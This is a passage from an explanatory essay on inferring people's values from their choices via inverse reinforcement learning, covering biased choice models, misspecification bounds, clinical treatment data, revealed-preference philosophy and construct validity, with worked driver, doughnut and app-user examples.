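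People constantly infer each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. An analyst can add some too, but he needs several. Assuming that the driver does better than chance by her own standards rules out the driver who always does what she hates. It doesn't rule out a reward that merely encodes her habits, because her behavior maximizes that reward. To rule out such a reward, he has to limit what the reward can depend on, for instance to minutes and tolls. To rule out the reflex driver, he has to assume that she would act differently if she wanted something else.

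Even the mildest of these assumptions can fail. The driver who misjudges the motorway takes the better road on only 35% of mornings, so at that junction she does worse than chance.

Evidence other than choices can help. The analyst could ask her how much time she thinks the motorway saves. If she says five minutes, he replaces the 11 in his equation with 5 and gets the correct weight of 0.2. He now has to assume that she reports her belief accurately and acts on it. Asking people directly about their values is less reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the answers can depend on question order.

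Difficult choices can also reveal more about what people want than easy ones. Suppose a clinician treats a possible infection whenever its probability exceeds a threshold *t*. At the threshold, treating and waiting are equally good, so a missed infection must be (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, or four times as bad if *t* is 0.2. If every patient is clearly infected or clearly healthy, almost any threshold fits the records, so an analyst needs doubtful cases to locate it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that uncertainty makes such trade-offs easier to identify, and that an analyst can sometimes recover them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

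That result can't extend to every mistake. A clinician who considers a missed infection only twice as bad might start treating at the same point if she believes the risk is one in three whenever it is really one in five.

### A doughnut shop on the way to a café

If an analyst has a particular bias in mind, the analyst can build it into the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation. In its example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in.

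They explain this with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. Say *k* is 1. The doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, when she regrets it, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. Without discounting, the doughnut totals 4 and the café 10. With discounting, her preference changes on the way:

| Where she is | Doughnut shop | Café |
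|---|---|---|
| 4 steps from the doughnut shop, 6 from the café | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.0 | 2/7 + 8/8 = 1.3 |
| 1 step from the doughnut shop, 3 from the café | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3.0 | 2/4 + 8/5 = 2.1 |

A woman sets off for a café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and ends up eating a doughnut. Someone who foresaw this might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues then considered three trips by one person, who went to the doughnut chain twice and once took the longer route to the café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. A model that does account for it instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour can be explained as a way to avoid the doughnuts.

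Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as support for their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The model's figure of 0.59 also depends on the prior probability assigned to very noisy choices. Even unanimous agreement would show only that the judges shared the model's assumptions, because nobody knew what the person wanted. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

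In another experiment, the judges had less information because they didn't know whether the walker was aware of which shops were open. They more often explained a doughnut trip by saying that the walker hadn't known about a nearer branch, or liked this one better, than by temptation.

### Modelling the wrong mistake

In a blog post on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans give examples of what can go wrong when an analyst misjudges what someone knows or how they plan. If a person walks to a closed café and the analyst assumes she knew it was closed, he may infer that she likes walking. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, he may infer that she wants to reset them. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, want its side effects, or have taken it by mistake.

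Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, a standard softmax model gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care about finishing.

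A model can make such an error and still predict behavior well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that correctly includes her goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%, so an analyst who compares accuracy would choose the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions that depend closely on the reward, such as the one for day 100.

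Some errors in the choice model do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors in this model affect the inferred reward. For the driver, assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the weights, so her inferred value of time stays the same. But wrongly assuming that she knows the travel times changes only one weight, and the wrong road then gets the higher inferred reward.

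### How small errors in the model can become large errors in the reward

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the distortion can be large. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, and the squared error in the inferred reward weights can still be more than half the largest possible.

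In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward has one unknown parameter, also between 0 and 1. She follows the standard model unless her parameter is below 0.001. In that case, she is a billion times more likely than the model implies to pick a number from one tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes her overall behaviour. But if the only recorded choice falls inside the interval, it is overwhelming evidence that her parameter is below 0.001, and an analyst who doesn't know about the quirk will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded data.

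They then prove a more encouraging result for people without such quirks:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

Here *θ*\* is the true set of weights and *θ̃* the inferred one, while *π*\* is how the person really chooses and *π̃* is the assumed model. The divergence *D*ₖₗ is the extra log loss from predicting with the assumed model instead of the real one, when both have the true weights. *c* measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. Under the assumed model, the best-fitting weights can have a log loss at most *D*ₖₗ lower than the true weights, so if the fit worsens quickly with distance, the two sets of weights must be close together.

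The result doesn't help much with the driver who misjudges the motorway. Her divergence is 0.175 nats and *c* is about 27.7 over the relevant range of weights, so the error can be at most 0.112 per minute. The actual error is 0.109, so the bound is nearly exact, but the estimate of her value of time is still wrong by more than half because her large misjudgement makes the error in the choice model large. The analyst can't detect this from the fit, since his model reproduces her 35% exactly, and he can't calculate the divergence without knowing her true weights.

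Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases, but these can be so loose that they rule out almost nothing. Suppose there are five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the person's is 0.9. The formula then allows a divergence of up to 100 nats.

The three results differ mainly in what they let the person do:

| Result | How the person may depart from the assumed model | Consequence |
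|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | In any way | Every reward fits |
| Hong and colleagues, pessimistic | Only slightly, but in any pattern | The reward can be very wrong |
| Hong and colleagues, optimistic | Choice probabilities must respond smoothly to the weights, in a way that rules out sudden quirks, and the data must identify one reward | The error in the reward shrinks with the error in the model |

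Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the position of the pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so the position inferred using a model of a near-perfect player was wrong. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the researchers mixed in more of an imitation model trained on the real players.

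This is good evidence that better models of people can lead to better inferred rewards, at least when the reward has only one parameter. But the researchers chose where the pad was, so they knew what people were aiming for and could learn how they play when pursuing that goal. Nobody can do the same with a driver, because that would require assigning how much she values her time before recording her mistakes.

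### Finding clinicians' mistakes

In medicine, analysts have tried to remove the mistakes before they infer the reward. Bovenzi and colleagues assume that clinicians are usually right when they agree. They infer a reward, use it to find and discard unusual treatment records, and then infer the reward again from the rest. They score each patient's whole course of treatment by how far the expected reward of each decision falls short of the best available, and in their main analysis they discard the worst-scoring half. They drop whole courses because a course with a few known mistakes probably contains others.

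This filtering would not remove a mistake that most clinicians share. Suppose 60% of treatment courses involve too much fluid and 40% the right amount. The first reward will favour too much fluid, and discarding the half of the courses that deviate most from it could remove every correct course, leaving only courses that contain the error.

Bovenzi and colleagues used records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. The discarded courses were not significantly associated with death in hospital in either group. The researchers reasonably reply that death is a crude measure of treatment, but they still have no outside evidence that the discarded decisions were worse. They also argue that the second reward isn't equivalent to the first, because it leads to different treatment. That difference doesn't show which reward is closer to what clinicians want.

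Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, look for mistakes in what happens to the patient next. One of their rules for sepsis flags a treatment if the patient's organ failure score and lactate both rise, with lactate at 4 or more and mean blood pressure outside the range 70 to 80. Another compares the result with those of similar patients. They train one policy to imitate the flagged treatments and another to imitate the rest while avoiding the flagged ones, then create a third by mixing the two in equal parts. Finally, they fit a reward that ranks the three in the intended order:

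$$J(\text{flagged})<J(\text{mixed})<J(\text{rest})$$

where *J* is the total discounted reward that a policy collects.

The ranking is an assumption, since nobody observed clinicians of three different abilities. A patient can also get worse after the best treatment, though comparing similar patients reduces this problem. Perera and colleagues estimate that their policy would reduce deaths from 21.4% to 11.9%, but the estimate comes from old records. One part of the evaluation had an effective sample size of 860 decisions, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' own policy.

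If a clinician tries something unusual and the patient improves, Bovenzi and colleagues would tend to discard the decision, while Perera and colleagues would keep it. Perera and colleagues' reward may be the better guide to treatment, but it partly encodes the researchers' own rules about good outcomes, so it is weaker evidence of what the clinicians were trying to achieve.

### People who are still learning

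Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an analyst can infer about someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film.

They first assume only that the person's average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The analyst can then do well by guessing that the person's latest action is the best one. In the simplest case, the analyst's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But no method can guarantee finding out *how much* better the best action is than the others, and the same is true when the person always takes the best action.

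An observer can learn more if the person follows the softmax model with a known noise level and her reward estimates approach the true rewards. In the long run, he can then infer how much more she values one action than another by counting how often she takes each. Suppose a driver new to a town takes road A half the time for 50 mornings and 88.1% of the time after that. After 100 mornings, her overall frequency implies that road A is worth 0.80 more to her than road B, but the true difference is 2. After 1,000 mornings, the implied difference is 1.83.

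The method works because the model assumes that her mistakes fade. If she never finds out how much time the motorway saves, observing her on more mornings won't help separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) allow mistakes to persist, but require the analyst to declare a limit on the loss they cause. The analyst finds every reward under which a given person's loss is within the limit, then keeps only the rewards that meet this condition for everyone.

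Suppose a driver takes road A on 60% of mornings, and the analyst assumes that her choices lose her at most 0.1 per trip on average. If road A is better, she misses its advantage on 40% of trips, so that advantage is at most 0.25. If road B is better, she misses its advantage on 60% of trips, so that advantage is at most 0.17. A second driver with the same limit takes road A on 95% of mornings, which lowers the limit on road B's advantage to about 0.11. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can narrow the rewards down to nearly the right set, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

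But if road A is really better by 0.5, the first driver loses 0.2 per trip, and the analyst has ruled out the true reward by declaring 0.1. To avoid this, the analyst would have to know how badly people choose before knowing what they want. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward, so it treats differences in taste as mistakes.

### Whether a lasting bias would pass the earlier checks

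The driver who underestimates time savings would pass most of the earlier checks with the wrong value of time:

| Check | Would the wrong reward pass? |
|---|---|
| Simulated recovery | Yes, unless the analyst simulates drivers who misjudge travel times |
| Held-out prediction | Yes, because she makes the same mistake on the held-out trips |
| Simulated behaviour | Yes, because simulated drivers take the motorway as often as she does |
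| Prediction after a change | Yes after a new toll, but not if she learns the real travel times |
| Expert inspection | Perhaps not, since €6.80 an hour is below the €8 to €25 a planner might expect, but a milder bias would pass |
| Stability | Yes, for as long as she keeps the belief, and across drivers if they share it |
| Endorsement | Probably, until somebody tells her how much time the motorway saves |

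The most useful test is therefore to change what she knows. Suppose the council puts up a sign with the current travel times, and she believes it. The analyst's reward still predicts that she will take the motorway on 35% of mornings, while her true weights predict 65%. If the true weights are right, her choices over 20 mornings would typically favour them over the analyst's reward by about 33 to 1. The analyst could still insist that the sign made her more impatient, but he would need some reason to think so.

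Other biases need other tests. If a platform suspects that a reader buys episodes on impulse, it could let her set a spending limit in the morning, before she is in the middle of a story. If she then lifted the limit at midnight, that would be good evidence of temptation, but the platform still wouldn't know which of the two decisions to respect.

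## Whether choices can show what people value

Suppose the analyst has the right model of how people choose, biases included, and his reward passes every behavioural test. He still needs an argument to get from the reward to what someone values:

1. The reward captures the person's preferences.
2. The person formed those preferences with adequate information and freedom.
3. Preferences formed in that way are what the person values, or reliably indicate it.

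Three examples can help test whether choices show what people value. A clinician gives fluid to patients with suspected sepsis because the hospital's protocol requires it. A delivery driver takes the fastest road because her employer fines her for arriving late. A video app user means to stop at 11 p.m. but scrolls until midnight.

### Whether choosing something means preferring it

Many economists define preference through choice, a view called revealed preference theory. On this view, saying that a driver prefers the motorway just means that she takes it, or would take it if she had the option. A reward that predicts her choices in enough settings therefore captures her preferences almost by definition.

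*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) objects that the claim "actions reveal preferences" is trivial on one reading and false on another. A man who joins a riot against the government would rather riot than not. But he may not want a new government. He may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out of it. Similarly, the clinician would rather follow the protocol than break it, but that doesn't show that she thinks fluid is best for the patient.

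Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think they ought to do even when something else would leave them better off. An economist who calls every choice a preference therefore can't also assume that satisfying preferences makes people better off.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a judgement, according to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). In his view, someone prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks bears on its value. The clinician's sense of duty and her fear of a lawsuit both count, so she may well prefer to follow the protocol. But Hausman denies that an observer can infer this ranking from her choices alone, because choices also depend on beliefs. A driver who wrongly thinks the free road is closed will take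 the toll road even if she prefers the free one.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that beliefs are needed only to describe the options. The free road wasn't among the options the mistaken driver thought she had, so her choice reveals nothing about how she ranks it. For the options she thought she had, preference can still mean choice.

People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and this view leaves out the mental causes of choice so that it can cover all of these. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds that the preferences in formal models are too specific to be ordinary motives. A model might include a preference for drinking coffee when one isn't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. The ordinary explanation is that the person wants coffee, and an observer has to infer that broader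 desire from a pattern of such preferences.

Either definition is defensible, but the analyst can't use Thoma's to show that the app user has a preference for another hour of videos and then Hausman's to show that the preference matters. Under Thoma's definition, the preference only describes what she does, so it gives nobody a reason to provide more videos. Under Hausman's, it is her considered ranking and does give a reason, but the analyst needs evidence that she ranked anything at all before she kept scrolling.

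### Adequate information and freedom

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which are tastes that would explain what someone did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five factors that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between the present and the future. At least two apply to the app user, since the next video starts unless she stops it and she won't feel the lost sleep until tomorrow.

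Passive choice can have a large effect. Laibson (2010) reports how many American employees had joined a company pension plan after a year in the job: about 50% when they only had to tick a box to join, 70% when the employer required them to decide either way, and 90% when the employer enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. With *μ* = 1, an analyst who ignored these formats would infer that joining is worth 0, 0.85 or 2.20 more than not joining. Each figure would correctly predict behaviour under its own format, and Laibson asks which of the three preferences is the normative one.

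The delivery driver's choices may not be free enough to show what she values. Suppose arriving on time is worth 3 points more to her than arriving late, so that, other things equal, she takes the fast road on 95% of trips. If 2.5 of those points come from the fine for lateness and 0.5 from her own dislike of being late, she would take it on only 62% of trips without the fine. An analyst who includes the fine as a feature can predict both figures, but the 95% still reflects a contract that the driver may have had little choice about signing.

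Everyone chooses under some constraints, so the analyst has to decide which ones stop a choice from counting as evidence of what a person values. Few people would say that a road toll makes a driver's choices unfree, but more would say so about a fine she can't afford. The analyst can't decide this from the driver's trips alone.

A constraint can also improve a choice. The sepsis protocol may draw on trials with thousands of patients, so that the clinician serves her own aims better by following it than by trusting her instinct. Or she may think it wrong for her patient and comply because she fears the consequences of deviating. Her treatment record would look the same either way, so to tell which is true, the analyst would need to see what she does when the hospital lets her deviate.

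### Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices

Beshears and colleagues name six approaches that jointly help to identify normative preferences. For the app user, they might look like this:

| Approach | What the analyst could do |
|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Fit a model with both preferences and biases, such as temptation |
| Active decisions | Have the app ask her whether to continue |
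| Asymptotic choice | Use the choices she settles on after long experience |
| Aggregated revealed preferences | Combine many users' choices so that individual errors cancel |
| Reported preferences | Ask her when she would like to stop |
| Informed preferences | Show her what late nights cost her and see what she chooses |

None of these is enough alone. Experience can entrench a habit instead of correcting it, and combining users' choices doesn't remove an error all the users share.

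The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel rely on choices but try to discard the bad ones. As Infante and colleagues describe the proposal, a planner separates the options themselves from "ancillary conditions", which are circumstances that may affect a choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. Suppose the user can stop at eleven, at midnight or at three in the morning:

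| How she decides | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| At noon, by setting a limit | Eleven, midnight, three |
| At eleven, when the app asks her | Eleven, midnight, three |
| At eleven, with the next video already playing | Midnight, eleven, three |

She always ranks three o'clock last, so the planner can respect that preference. Her choices between eleven and midnight conflict, so the planner initially leaves those two times unranked. If there is evidence that autoplay impairs her attention, the planner can drop the last row and rank eleven above midnight. That evidence has to come from outside her choices. An ordinary IRL fit would instead assign a number to each stopping time, which ranks them all even where her choices conflict.

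Other economists correct the choices with a model of the bias. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient earlier answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. The physician fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removes both biases and uses the corrected model to choose. An analyst who builds temptation into an IRL model and then removes it to make recommendations does much the same.

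### The dispute about an inner chooser

Infante and colleagues call such corrections preference purification. They say the approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they argue that nobody has shown this inner agent to exist. Purifying someone's choices means working out what the inner agent would have chosen.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason for such a difference, so at least one of the valuations is wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

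Their main argument concerns Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They imagine a version of Joe with perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If preference purification works, this super-reasoner should choose the same food however the two are placed. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but there may be no correct way to weigh pleasure against health. If his reasoning doesn't rank the two, he breaks no rule of logic by taking the more prominent one, as he and Joe are both inclined to do. He could make himself form a fixed preference, but it might be arbitrary, and it would hardly be a preference that Joe had all along.

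Infante and colleagues argue that the slow, reflective side of the mind that some psychologists describe probably evolved later than the automatic processes, to support them, so there's no reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. This is their answer to a defender who might identify the inner agent with that side.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the resulting attitudes fit together. On the structural account, the analyst can look for preferences that fit together without assuming that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside the person, which answers the charge of bad psychology. But if several sets of preferences fit together equally well, the analyst still needs a reason to choose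 one. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to define. If two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because people want to pay less. The driver who misjudges how much time the motorway saves is similarly wrong about a fact, and the analyst can correct for it. But the app user may know every relevant fact and still weigh sleep against videos differently at noon and at midnight. If so, there might be no single preference to recover, even with a perfect model of her biases.

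### From preferences to values

Hausman denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even consistent and well-informed ones. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people tend to choose what they reasonably believe will benefit them. But people also knowingly sacrifice their own interests. A clinician who stays with a dying patient after her shift shows what matters to her, even if staying leaves her exhausted. An analyst therefore has to say whether "values" means what matters to a person or what is good for them.

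An inferred reward may also describe a person's choices correctly but capture only a means to what she values. The weight on lateness correctly describes the delivery driver's choices, but she may care about punctuality only because she needs the wages, and about the wages only because of her children. Software that treated punctuality as one of her values might rush her even when her wages don't depend on it, such as on the way to a picnic.

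Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise using preferences as the target for AI systems. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what values mean to people, and that some values may not be comparable on one scale. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. For treatment software, those might be standards of good care that patients, clinicians and hospitals accept, regardless of the reward an analyst infers from the clinicians' records.

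A defender of preferences could reply that people negotiating a standard must consult their preferences, and that their later choices can reveal that the standard serves them badly. The defender could also drop the single scale and allow incomplete rankings, as Bernheim and Rangel do. These are good reasons to keep using choices as evidence, but they don't show that choices should override a standard whenever the two conflict.

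### Measuring something that has no answer key

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure traits such as anxiety, because no observation settles how anxious someone is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how researchers can still find evidence to support a test. The researcher states a theory connecting the trait to observable things, derives predictions from it, and checks them. Cronbach and Meehl call the trait a construct and the set of connections a nomological network.

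In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies support the anxiety interpretation, finding that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how badly people think after painful shocks (0.55), and with another anxiety scale (0.68). The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which also supports that interpretation because it makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

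Cronbach and Meehl give the most credit to predictions that differ widely from each other, because a rival theory is less likely to get them all right. Ten accurate predictions of a driver's routes are therefore weaker evidence for an inferred reward than three accurate predictions, one each about which route she takes, why she takes it and whether she regrets it.

For the app user, the analyst would first write down what should follow if the reward measures what she values:

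| Evidence | Prediction | What else could explain a match |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | She picks high-reward evenings even when she plans ahead with autoplay off | Habit |
| Stated reasons | Before she sees the reward, she names the same priorities | She makes up reasons to fit what she usually does |
| Considered approval | She still endorses such evenings after a month and after seeing the total hours | Politeness, or the way the analyst presents the totals |
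| Regret | She regrets low-reward evenings more often | Unrelated bad luck on those evenings |
| Well-being | She feels and sleeps better in high-reward weeks | A quieter month at work |

The well-being prediction applies only if the reward is supposed to measure what is good for the clinician. She could be acting on her values when she stays late even if the prediction is false for her.

The analyst also needs measures that should not match the inferred reward, such as impulsiveness or the number of notifications each user gets. Cronbach and Meehl show how such measures can limit a claim about what a test measures. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher defines as irrelevant to creativity, at least 16% of the test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test correlates at 0.60 with a relevant laboratory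 task, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%. That share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%. An analyst with many users could set the same kind of limits on an inferred reward, using impulsiveness as the irrelevant measure and considered approval as the relevant one.

The lower limit is tentative because the two measures may both reflect something irrelevant. Suppose users' self-image accounts for half the variation in the inferred rewards and half the variation in users' approval, and the rest of each is independent noise. The two would correlate at 0.50 even if neither contained any information about what people value.

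Several of the sources in the table could share errors in this way:

- Reasons, approval and reported well-being all rely on what people say, so mood, wording and the wish to look good can affect all of them. Infante and colleagues also cite evidence that people judging their lives give too much weight to whatever they are currently thinking about.
- Choices and approval can rest on the same false belief, as with a driver who misjudges travel times.
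- Regret and well-being both depend on luck. A clinician may regret a sound decision because the patient died.
- All five can reflect adaptation. A driver who has worked under fines for ten years may choose punctuality, praise it, and feel uneasy without it.

Another questionnaire does little to solve these problems. The analyst learns more from evidence with different weaknesses, such as sleep records, or from data on drivers whose employers never fined them.

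Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers carry out the validation programme that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid. Analysts who infer rewards would have to follow the programme more consistently than psychologists, who invented it.

### When the evidence conflicts

Cronbach and Meehl advise against choosing any one measure in advance as the final standard. The usual choice is the person's own considered opinion. Early intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' judgements. Once the tests had enough other support, a high score could count as evidence against three teachers who thought a child stupid. In principle, an inferred reward could likewise be used to correct what someone says about herself, but only after it had fit many different kinds of evidence.

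When a prediction fails, the measure or the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor test. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise any of these if they then test the revision on new data. An analyst who dismisses a user's regret because the user was tired should predict that the user won't regret similar evenings when rested, and then check.

When sources conflict, it is therefore most useful to look for a specific error in one of them. If the clinician's treatments contradict her stated reasons, the analyst can present her with simulated patients the protocol doesn't cover. If she treats them as her reasons imply, those reasons are the better guide to what she values, and her usual treatments mostly reflect the protocol. If the delivery driver keeps choosing fast roads but reports more and more stress, the employer could suspend the fines in randomly chosen weeks. If she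 slows down and feels better in those weeks, her choices under the fines deserve less weight.

The app user is a harder case, because neither her noon decision nor her midnight one is clearly the mistake. The analyst could give her the facts, turn off autoplay, and ask her at several times of day over a month. If she settles on eleven o'clock, that answer should count for more than her old scrolling, because it stayed the same under conditions that could have changed it. If her answer keeps changing with the hour, Infante and colleagues may be right that there is nothing more to find. The analyst should then report that the two options are unranked, and the app should let her set and change a limit instead of choosing for her based on an inferred number.

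People also have to agree on what they are measuring. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks only and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Similarly, someone who thinks a person's values are her considered judgements will treat the clinician's approval of her late shifts as strong evidence, while someone who thinks they are whatever makes her life go well will want to know how she is sleeping. More data can show how much her judgements differ from what makes her life go well, but not which of the two software should act on.
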